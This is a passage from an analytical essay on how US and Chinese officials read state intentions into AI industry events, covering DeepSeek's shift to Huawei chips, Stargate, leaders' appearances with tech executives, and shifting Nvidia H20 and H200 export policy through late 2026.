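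The state's involvement in DeepSeek had grown by October, when some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. The investment gives the state a financial stake in the company's success, though it does not by itself let officials schedule a launch. State influence therefore deserves more weight in interpreting a DeepSeek launch in 2027 than it did in January 2025. The investment is not evidence of state influence over R1, because it came after DeepSeek had already succeeded.

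### V4 and the move to Huawei chips

The later models are harder to interpret because DeepSeek's commercial needs and Beijing's wishes increasingly coincide. In a paper on V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek said it trailed the best models because it lacked enough computing power for the main stage of training, Tom's Hardware reported. V4 followed in April 2026, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. Before the release, DeepSeek gave Huawei several weeks to adapt its software to the model, but did not give Nvidia and its American competitor AMD the same chance, as it normally would.

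More cooperation with Huawei came after V4:

- In June the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had carried out post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training, on DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model. The team used 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, as James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports.
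- On 30 September DeepSeek added Ascend support to several of its programming tools.
- On 1 December it released the code with which it runs a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend chips, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).
- DeepSeek plans to make Ascend 950 chips the core hardware for training V5 in 2027, according to Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*.

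*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips as a trade. Huawei supplies computing power that DeepSeek needs and cannot otherwise buy, and DeepSeek gives Huawei, which has no leading AI laboratory of its own, a way to prove that its chips work. The paper does not treat the choice as purely commercial, since it also mentions "external and internal pressure" to build an entirely Chinese system. The choice could also look like a company following orders, because China's government wants the country to make its own chips. American export controls contributed too, by making the alternative to Huawei scarce.

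DeepSeek said it made the December release to help more teams use domestic computing platforms. This wording suits the government, and the state-run Global Times reported it alongside a surge in Huawei-related shares (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). But a company that depends on Huawei's chips also benefits if other programmers improve the chips' software.

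Withholding V4 from Nvidia and AMD is more revealing, because it probably hurt DeepSeek. Many of its users abroad run its models on American chips, and giving the chipmakers early access would have helped those users. That points towards government influence, but DeepSeek may also have had a private motive. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, in a probable breach of export controls. The official said the chips were at a data centre in Inner Mongolia and expected DeepSeek to remove the technical traces of their use (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). If the official was right, DeepSeek might not have wanted American engineers to examine the model before release.

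Nvidia had dismissed earlier reports of smuggled Blackwells as far-fetched. If the official was right, DeepSeek still preferred American chips for its most demanding work while promoting Huawei's for running the finished model. That would suggest the company was balancing its own needs against official policy rather than simply carrying the policy out.

### What Washington did in response

The first American reaction was about competition. Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" but also a positive development, since companies might now get the same results for less money. Some of his advisers spoke of a "Sputnik moment". That comparison assumes R1 can be attributed to the Chinese state, but a hedge fund paid for R1, whereas the Soviet state built and launched Sputnik. Winter-Levy expected the episode to intensify the race on both sides, because the discovery that China could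 compete would encourage China and alarm the United States. R1 could therefore make both governments more competitive without being evidence that either was competitive beforehand.

The House of Representatives then barred its offices from using the DeepSeek app for official work while it reviewed the product. Several other governments also banned or blocked the app amid concern about privacy and censorship. The case for these measures rests on where user data goes and what Chinese authorities could do with it, so it holds even if Beijing did not know about R1 before its release.

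Export controls depend even less on a reading of Chinese intentions. Members of Congress from both parties called for limits on the H20 chip because DeepSeek had shown how much a Chinese company could do with weaker chips. Winter-Levy argued that controls could still slow China's efforts to build a strong AI industry and spread powerful systems through its economy and military. This argument is about capability, so it applies to a private Chinese company as much as to a state laboratory.

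The same is true of a rule the Trump administration announced on 16 November 2026, which restricts overseas data centres and aims to counter smuggling (PBS News, *U.S. works to close loophole that let China access advanced AI chips*, 2026). That day, Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) described research that found traces of Blackwell chips in six Chinese models, and named overseas data centres as a possible route.

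The US government came closest to acting on a claim about DeepSeek's loyalties in 2025, when a committee of officials from several departments approved adding it and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to ship goods, software or technology to anyone on the list, and the department usually refuses to grant one. By then, the public allegations against DeepSeek concerned its conduct, namely supporting the military and trying to evade chip controls. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of improperly copying abilities from their models.

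The Commerce Department never published the listing. According to *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters investigation, the administration was trying to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The next day, Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) quoted a view that the delay, if true, was "a positive signal" for US-China relations. Chinese observers had stronger evidence of Washington's intentions than Americans had when they tried to infer Beijing's from R1, since the US government itself decides who goes on the list. But they were interpreting a decision that Washington had not announced. The delay suggested that the administration wanted calmer relations with China that year, but it did not change the officials' finding that DeepSeek was a security risk.

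## Heads of government appearing with AI company leaders

Liang Wenfeng's meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's launch was the first of five occasions between January 2025 and September 2026 when Chinese or American leaders appeared publicly with the heads of AI and chip companies. Foreign observers often read these occasions as signs of what the government wanted. To judge whether they were right, it helps to separate what a government commits at such an event, such as money, permits or policy changes, from the prestige it lends. Commitments use up resources, and outsiders can check later whether the government kept them. Prestige is usually weak evidence of what a government wants, since any leader can pose for a photograph with a famous guest.

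| Event | Heads of AI and chip companies present | What the government committed |
|---|---|---|
| Li Qiang's symposium, 20 January 2025 | Liang (DeepSeek) | Nothing for AI companies in particular |
| Stargate announcement, 21 January 2025 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Larry Ellison (Oracle) | Help with building and electricity, but no money |
| Xi Jinping's symposium, 17 February 2025 | Liang, Ren Zhengfei (Huawei), Jack Ma (Alibaba), Pony Ma (Tencent) | Help for private companies in general |
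| Trump's trip to Beijing, May 2026 | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (Tesla and SpaceX) | A request to Xi to open China to American business |
| State dinner for Xi, 24 September 2026 | Altman, Huang, Musk, Lisa Su (AMD), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | Nothing for the guests |

### Two symposia in Beijing

Li called the January meeting to collect opinions on the draft Government Work Report, the premier's annual statement of policy, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025). The newsletter Geopolitechs lists nine speakers. Liang was the only one from a company that builds language models, and the others included two bankers, a hospital's deputy director, the deputy director of the National Library and a world champion gymnast. In the state broadcaster's account, Li talked about fiscal policy, looser monetary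 policy and people's incomes, called for innovation in general terms, and did not mention DeepSeek or R1.

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025) interpreted Premier Li Qiang's invitation to DeepSeek as a sign that top policymakers had "officially taken notice" of the company. A year later, Li invited the head of MiniMax, another Chinese AI company. He was only the second representative of an AI company to attend the premier's symposium, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. Since Li gave the seat to a competitor the next year, he more likely wanted to hear from somebody in the industry than to mark DeepSeek as the state's chosen laboratory.

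Xi's symposium in February 2025 was a bigger occasion, the first high-level meeting of its kind since 2018. Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025) reported that technology entrepreneurs made up a larger share of the guests than before. Liang attended but was not one of the six business leaders who spoke. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) identified him in the footage, and Fortune (2025) also reported that he was there. Xi offered government action on financing difficulties, late payments and market barriers, according to China Policy's *Xi chairs symposium on private enterprise*. Any private company could benefit from these measures.

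RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, concluded from Liang's attendance that Beijing had made AI a core part of its national strategy. That may well be true, but one guest's attendance is poor evidence for it, especially since New Hope, an animal feed company, had a speaking slot and DeepSeek did not. The larger share of technology companies among the guests is better evidence because it reflects a choice about the whole guest list.

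Outsiders could learn more from Jack Ma's presence than from Liang's. In 2020 officials had halted the stock market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group, and Ma had largely kept out of sight since. RIETI describes his reappearance as a signal that the government was moving from strict regulation of private companies to support. A government still trying to intimidate its technology companies would have had good reason to leave Ma out, while almost any Chinese government would have been glad to show off Liang that month.

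### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Trump appeared at the White House with Altman, Ellison and Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank. They announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund, so the only government with a financial interest in the group was Abu Dhabi's.

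Trump said he would use emergency declarations to get the data centres built, and would make it easy for the companies to generate their own electricity. But construction had already begun in Texas, so the project did not depend on the ceremony. Musk claimed that the partners did not have the money. Two days after the launch, Trump replied that the government was not putting up any, and that he hoped the partners did have it.

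The government committed no money, and the help it offered was real but fairly general, since a president who wants data centres built quickly would want to help other companies' projects too. It also lent the project a great deal of prestige, and the staging made a corporate spending plan look like a national programme. Altman added to this impression by telling Trump that the companies could not have done it without him. That is natural to say to a president at his own event, but a foreign official trying to work out who was behind the project could easily have taken it literally.

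Some people abroad described Stargate as an American national project. In February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI and called it France's equivalent of what the United States had announced with Stargate. Most of the money he attributed to the United States was money companies hoped to raise.

*DeepSeek diplomacy* (2025), a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, went further. It said the world was now asking whether the American state and its technology companies were still separate under the Trump administration. It cited Musk's official role in the government. That role is a better basis for the question than Stargate, because Musk and his team had gained access to the Treasury's payments data, while Stargate's partners had received a public appearance with Trump and some promises about electricity.

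A rival could soundly infer from the event that Trump wanted a lot of computing power built in the United States soon, because he offered to use presidential powers for it. The $500 billion figure is much weaker evidence of his intentions. It mostly shows how much demand for AI the companies expected, or wanted investors to expect.

### Jensen Huang's seat on Air Force One

The White House published its list of executives for Trump's Beijing trip on Monday 11 May 2026, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang was not on it. Observers immediately began to interpret his absence. Feng and Ji (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang joins Trump's trip to China at last minute*, report speculation that Washington had little interest in relaxing its export controls. Semafor quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought Huang's absence signalled that American chip companies had little to discuss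 with the Chinese government.

The next day Huang boarded the president's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska, and the interpretation reversed. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), written at an AI governance centre in Shanghai, says some observers now saw "a subtle signal from Washington to Beijing".

There are several accounts of how Huang came to be on the plane:

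- A person familiar with the events told Semafor that Trump had phoned Huang that morning, after seeing reports that he was not coming.
- Unnamed Nvidia sources told Caixin, a Chinese financial news outlet, that the arrangement had been ready two days earlier. The Fudan centre reports this beside the signal interpretation.
- A White House spokesman described it as a change in scheduling, according to Quartz (2026).

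If Semafor's source is right, Trump was responding to American press coverage and may hardly have been thinking about Beijing. In Caixin's version, officials had planned the gesture for two days. That is more deliberate than a phone call over breakfast, so the gesture could still have been a message, although this version is sometimes taken to make it less significant. If Caixin is right, American policy did not suddenly change between Monday and Tuesday. But its version doesn't explain why the White House published a list without Huang's name at roughly the time the planning began.

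Trump said that opening China to American businesses would be his "first request" to Xi. The American side then gave no clear message on chips. The US trade representative said that export controls had not been a major topic, while Trump first told reporters that the matter had not come up and then said that it had. Nvidia's sales to China depended on licences and Beijing's consent, and travelling on the plane did not get Huang either of these.

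The invitation was politically risky for Trump, which makes it more informative than most of these appearances. Semafor reports that he and Huang had earlier discussed how Huang's presence might attract unwanted scrutiny, and Republicans who favour a hard line on China had already criticised Trump for letting Nvidia sell more advanced chips there. Trump took Huang anyway, which suggests that he cared more about American sales in China than about that criticism. This is some evidence against the view that his main aim was to deny China computing power.

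### The state dinner and the missing Chinese executives

In September the White House released the guest list for Xi's state dinner, which ABC News reproduced in *Who was invited to China state dinner* (2026). The list shows only who was invited, but reporters saw many of the guests there. Weissert's *Trump's state dinner for Xi features sea bass* (2026) describes Altman signing autographs on arrival and Huang wearing a tuxedo. The News International's *Inside Trump's Xi dinner* (2026) reports that Huang, Musk, Su and Apple's Tim Cook sat at Trump's table.

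The companies gave the president as much prestige at this event as he gave them. *Trump Elevates Tech Titans at U.S.-China Summit* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Trump had "almost treated them like an extension of his administration". Jean-Pierre Cabestan, a political scientist in Hong Kong, thought that Trump had wanted to show off American technology and had succeeded. But having dinner together is not evidence that the company leaders and Trump agreed on policy. Altman and Musk had called for a slowdown in AI earlier that month, and Trump had refused it.

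The Chinese delegation accounted for only 19 of the 134 names on the list and included no company heads, whereas 15 businesspeople accompanied Xi to the United States in 2015, according to Gulf Times' *China leaves business leaders at home for Washington summit* (2026). Steve Tsang, director of the SOAS China Institute in London, inferred that trade deals were not Xi's priority, since he would otherwise have brought senior business leaders.

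This inference is doubtful because Xi may not have chosen to travel without executives. Reuters' *China's Xi to visit Washington without CEO delegation, sources say* (2026) reports that Beijing had tried to bring a business delegation. One source said that American officials did not want companies they linked to the Chinese military, and another said only that the White House had other priorities. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, also believed that China had wanted to bring executives, but he blamed bureaucracy and visa problems for companies in sensitive industries such as AI. Several Chinese executives flew to Washington separately, according to The Straits Times' *Tech titans mingle with Trump and Xi at state dinner* (2026). Their trips suggest that Chinese businesses were still interested in the visit.

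Both sources spoke to Reuters anonymously, and there may have been more than one reason for the absences. Still, anyone who took them as a sign of Chinese priorities was assuming that Beijing controlled the guest list for a dinner in Washington.

### The case that this is ordinary commercial diplomacy

A sceptic would say that none of these events needs a strategic explanation. Leaders have long taken executives abroad to win orders. Trump took 27 to China in 2017, before language models mattered to governments, and the first list in 2026 had 16 or 17, depending on the source. Huang had also recently joined Trump on visits to the Middle East and Britain. The September guests included the heads of Boeing, ExxonMobil, Pfizer and Citigroup, and observers did not treat their presence as a signal about aircraft or oil.

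The companies also had clear commercial reasons to be there. Huang has put China's market for AI chips at $50 billion, and said in April 2026 that Nvidia's share of it had fallen from about 90% to zero, so he very likely wanted to join the trip.

This view accounts for most of what happened in May and September. By 2026 the technology companies were among the most valuable in America, so a guest list drawn from big business would have included many of them even if Trump had no interest in AI. The view explains Stargate less well, because that event had no foreign buyer to impress and came with an offer of presidential help. It also does little to explain Jack Ma's invitation, which mattered because of how officials had treated him before. In both cases, the departure from custom is the informative part.

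### Whether a leader can take an endorsement back

An endorsement can affect how foreign governments interpret what the company says later. Officials can usually answer a complaint about a company by saying that it is a private business they have little to do with, but this is less believable once their country's leader has endorsed it. Criticising the company would also embarrass the leader who praised it, which is a mild version of what Fearon called tying hands. The company's own statements may further weaken officials' claims of distance. Nvidia's spokesperson said Huang was going to Beijing "to support America and the administration's goals", and Chinese officials could quote this if Washington later described Nvidia's sales pitch as a private matter.

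In the earlier probability model, an endorsement changes an observer's estimate of *k*, the chance that the government decides what the company does. Suppose the observer thinks *k* is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, and that leaders are twice as likely to endorse a company they control as one they don't. An endorsement then raises the chance that *k* is 0.7 from a half to two-thirds. After a launch, the observer should put the probability that the government is competitive at 69%, compared with 65% without the endorsement as evidence. Even this small change depends on the assumption that leaders favour companies they control, and American presidents may simply favour famous ones.

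Past cases suggest that governments can turn against a company they have embraced when they want to. Jack Ma was among the businesspeople who travelled with Xi in 2015, and five years later Chinese officials stopped the listing of his company Ant. Trump distanced the government from Stargate's finances within two days of announcing the project. He also rejected Altman and Musk's slowdown but still had both men to dinner.

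An endorsement makes it harder for a government to deny its connection with a company, but not much harder to contradict or punish the company. A leader who dislikes an endorsed company's statement may still let it pass to avoid embarrassment. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than it would be for a company the leader had never met, and open contradiction is stronger evidence of what the leader thinks. Foreign observers who have seen photographs of the leader with the company's head may well mistake silence for consent.

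## Nvidia's chips for China

Nvidia needs the US Commerce Department's permission to sell its more powerful AI chips to China. A company's actions reveal most about its government's intentions when the government could have stopped them, so Beijing should be able to learn more about Washington's intentions from these sales than from a model launch or a state dinner. But the sales have been very hard to interpret. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration halted them, restarted them in exchange for a share of the revenue, allowed the sale of a far more powerful chip, and then tightened the rules again, while its senior officials gave inconsistent explanations.

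### Chips designed to fit the rules

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered chips that reached limits on both computing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia cut the chip's data exchange speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, left its computing performance unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It adapted the newer H100 in the same way to make the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

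A year later the Commerce Department dropped the limit on data exchange and set new thresholds based mainly on performance. It scores performance by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the number of bits in each number the chip handles. One threshold was 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular threshold so that China could do AI with it, she would control the new chip the very next day.

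Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the export-control thresholds that Washington had set to limit Chinese AI. The chip's score was 32 points under the line, which was mostly evidence of how much Nvidia wanted Chinese customers. Chinese officials who saw H20s arriving legally might have concluded instead that the Americans were not serious about the controls.

### The H20, stopped and restarted

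On 9 April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages in a securities filing and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion. The government said it was worried that H20s might end up in Chinese supercomputers. The H20 calculates fairly slowly, but its very fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. The Commerce Department said it was acting on the president's directive to protect national and economic security.

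The administration reversed itself three months later. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump in July, and on the 14th the company announced that officials had promised it licences. In August it emerged that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and Huang had bargained him down. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected at least 15%, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it.

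A payment to the government in August did not reduce any danger the H20 had posed in a Chinese supercomputer in April. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave one explanation for the policy change when he called the H20 a negotiating chip that the Americans had used in trade talks with China. By that account, the April restriction was partly leverage.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's explanation did more damage. On 15 July he told CNBC that the United States would not sell China its best, second-best or third-best chips. He said the aim of selling the fourth-best was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The Financial Times reported in August that some senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, and that the agencies in charge of the internet, economic planning and industry then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

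Chinese officials had reason to take the remark seriously, since a seller trying to please a customer wouldn't talk about addicting them. But Lutnick was speaking to Americans and had to defend the sale to people who wanted to stop it. The argument would have helped him do that whether or not it was the real reason for the policy.

Nvidia made the same argument. Huang had long lobbied for access to China, and Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he largely convinced Trump and Lutnick that selling weaker chips there was good for national security, because it kept China dependent and discouraged it from developing alternatives. Chinese officials who treated Lutnick's remark as a state strategy were therefore partly hearing a company's argument for its own sales. The intention was still real if the government adopted it, but it was easier to reverse because other companies were lobbying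 too, and some, such as Anthropic, wanted tighter controls.

### The H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. The H200 scores about 15,800 on the Commerce Department's measure of chip performance, more than six times as much as the H20 and about the same as the H800, which Washington had banned in 2023. On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department publicised a case against a network accused of smuggling H100s and H200s.

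The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule let officials consider applications case by case instead of refusing them by default. Nvidia could sell China at most half as many H200s as it sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first. The government's 25% became a tariff on chips entering the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes. The chips were probably routed through the United States because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports.

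By May the department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Fudan University puts the limit at 75,000 chips per buyer, while *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts it at 100,000.

The table sets out the explanations given at each stage. Jamieson Greer is the US trade representative and Marco Rubio is secretary of state.

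| Stage | Nvidia | Trump | Other American officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 sales resume, July–August 2025 | Officials had promised licences | The H20 was obsolete | Lutnick: sell China only the fourth-best chip. Bessent: the H20 was leverage in trade talks |
| H200 decision, December 2025 | It struck a thoughtful balance | Xi had responded positively | A federal prosecutor: such chips are integral to modern military uses |
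| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Huang, in April: giving up China's market was a disservice to America | Chip controls "didn't come up", then they "did come up" | Greer: they were not a major topic. Rubio: it would be "dumb" to sell China technology it could copy |
| H200 shipments end, November 2026 | No reason given | He understood "both sides" | Bessent: several departments had wanted tougher action |

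The May statements conflict less than they seem to. Greer's account fits Trump's second version, since a subject can come up briefly without being a major topic. Rubio acknowledged that Trump had allowed certain chips to be sold, and he objected to giving up America's cutting-edge advantages, which is compatible with selling an older chip. Trump's two answers do contradict each other, however, and he added that "something could happen on that", which left Beijing to guess whether he was offering a further concession.

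### Where deliveries stand

Washington had licensed the sale of 75,000 H200s to each of ten buyers, about 750,000 in total. Beijing was willing to admit far fewer. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites a July report that Chinese approvals could total fewer than 200,000.

Deliveries were smaller still. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*). A month later Chinese customs was still blocking licensed H200s, according to Stan (2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Reuters and Stan can both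 be right if Beijing was letting in small batches and stopping the rest.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them and that its forecast included none. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The forecast is weak evidence that the trade is over. *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late August, about a month into the quarter in which it made those sales, Nvidia had also expected no data-centre revenue from China.

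Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the real price. Either Nvidia did not record most of them as sales to China that quarter, or the estimate is far too high.

### What Beijing could conclude

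Chinese officials could read this history as containment, meaning an attempt to hold back China's AI. The best evidence for this reading is that Washington kept Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips off the Chinese market throughout. It also tightened controls in November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to use advanced American chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

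The cost to American business makes this evidence more persuasive. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Kress said strong demand elsewhere would protect total revenue, but an administration that cared only about Nvidia's sales would not have taken the risk. The H200 licences count against the containment reading, because a government determined to hold China back would probably not license 750,000 chips as powerful as ones it had already banned.

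The revenue shares involved tiny sums. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, so a 15% share would have brought in at most $7.5 million. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of H200s comes to about $600 million, or roughly 45 minutes of federal spending. The government might have hoped for much more, since it did not know how few chips Beijing would admit. Still, the payments make more sense as a way to present the sales to American voters as a good deal than as the reason for allowing them.

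Lutnick's remark and the choice of older chips for export support the idea of a plan to keep China dependent on American chips, but Washington's conduct as a supplier does not. It cut off H20 sales without warning, allowed them again three months later, and required American testing of the H200, which Fudan University says heightened Chinese fears of tampering and hidden back doors. A supplier that wants customers to rely on it keeps deliveries steady. Whatever Lutnick intended, Washington gave Chinese buyers good reasons to look for a domestic alternative.

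The remaining explanation is disorder, and the evidence for it became much stronger in November 2026 with the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Caputo and Curi, drawing on six sources, report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick stalled, warning of a trade war. The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. But Bessent confirmed the split on television, saying that Treasury, State, the Pentagon and the trade representative had all wanted Megaspeed on the blacklist for months, but "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Huang resigned that month in a scandal over his relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspects of working for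 China.

An official document shows the same division. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, announced the data-centre rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Departments do not usually credit their rules to other parts of government. *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House* (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026) reports that hours after the White House ordered the crackdown, Trump told reporters he understood both sides and would make a decision, as if the question were still open.

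Some Chinese officials seem to have adopted this reading. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, says that Chinese officials partly blame infighting in Washington for the newest restrictions, which gives China a reason to stay close to Trump (quoted in China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026). Xi greeted Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November, a rare gesture. The next day's talks left the dispute over chips unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

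This interpretation is sounder than the other three because it explains the reversals as well as the individual decisions. It may still put too much faith in Trump. If Caputo and Curi's sources are right, he sided three times with the officials who wanted tougher enforcement, and Lutnick, whose remark about addiction had offended Beijing the year before, was the obstacle.

### Beijing's own restrictions

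American officials faced a similar puzzle, because China spent much of this period turning away chips that its companies wanted. On 31 July 2025, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any back doors. In September, the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China.

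China's approach to the H200 was more selective. In 2026, Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models but should prioritize Chinese chips for running them. James adds that most of the chips each company could buy under American licenses had to stay outside mainland China.

Trump said in May that China had not approved purchases "because they chose not to" and wanted to develop its own chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. Fudan University objects that such explanations risk "mistaking effect for cause", because the American conditions made the deals unattractive. To Beijing, accepting them could mean letting Washington take a cut of China's computing industry and set the rules for its supply.

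The timing favours Trump's explanation, at least for how the resistance began. The regulator summoned Nvidia before the 15% payment became public and months before the H200 came with compulsory testing in the United States, so those terms cannot have been the original reason. Lutnick's remark and the lawmakers' tracking proposals came before the summons and may have contributed. But an insult would not explain why officials later distinguished between training and running models. That distinction looks like industrial policy, because it admits foreign chips where Chinese ones are weakest and reserves the rest of the market for domestic makers.

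The restrictions are also good evidence of what the Chinese state wants because they go against the wishes of Chinese companies. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Without the restrictions, these companies would very probably have bought the H200s in Hong Kong.

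So Beijing gave up a large amount of computing power to protect its chipmakers. That counts against the American view that China is racing to build the most powerful AI, since a government with that aim would have let the chips in. The sacrifice was smaller than it looks, because Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in data centres abroad. If the November rule ends those rentals and Beijing still refuses H200s, the evidence against a race will be considerably stronger.

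China's government may be divided too. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Waldvogel and colleagues that leaders want to keep pace with American AI companies, but that the more influential parts of Beijing want to end the country's reliance on Nvidia. He therefore doubted that the November rule would provoke much reaction. The Commerce Ministry has nevertheless threatened countermeasures. This threat does not show that the advocates of self-reliance have lost, because a government can reject American chips and still object when Washington takes the choice away.

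### Whether a divided government has one intention

A rival that ignores divisions within the US government can badly misjudge even what the president wants. Suppose Chinese analysts think it equally likely that Trump does or does not want to punish chip diversion, and then see him pass up three chances to act. If they assume that his orders take effect nine times in ten, they will conclude that there is about a 0.1% chance he wants action. If the Commerce Department carries out such orders only one time in five, the correct figure is about 34%. It rises to 44% if a single official's resistance explains all three failures, because they then count as only one piece of evidence.

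These numbers are illustrative, but they show why American policy on the H20 and H200 cannot reveal a single intention. Bessent wanted tougher enforcement, Lutnick wanted to avoid a trade war, and Trump agreed with each of them at different times. Each decision mostly showed who had prevailed at the time. To predict the next one, a Chinese analyst would have done better to ask which department had to sign it than what America wanted.

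Beijing could soundly infer that Washington meant to keep its lead in AI chips, whichever official won the argument over older ones. Lutnick defended chip sales by promising that China would not get the best chips, Rubio wanted to preserve America's cutting-edge advantages, and Trump kept Blackwell chips out of the deal when he approved the H200. They disagreed about how far behind China should be and how much trade to risk to keep it there, but none of them proposed letting it catch up.

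## The American turn to open-weight models

American companies need a licence to sell advanced chips to China, but they can publish an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, without asking the government. On 23 July 2025 the White House called for leading American open models. Thirteen days later OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. Probably OpenAI and the White House were both reacting to Chinese competition, and OpenAI then described its release in terms the White House would like. From abroad, though, the release could easily look like a company carrying out government policy.

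### From a Reddit answer to gpt-oss

Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would publish its models' weights. Altman replied that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new strategy was "not our current highest priority" (Willison, 2025).

In its March submission to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek state-controlled and argued that the United States needed both open and closed models to encourage "the building of AI on American rails". By the start of April, OpenAI had announced that it would release an open-weight model.

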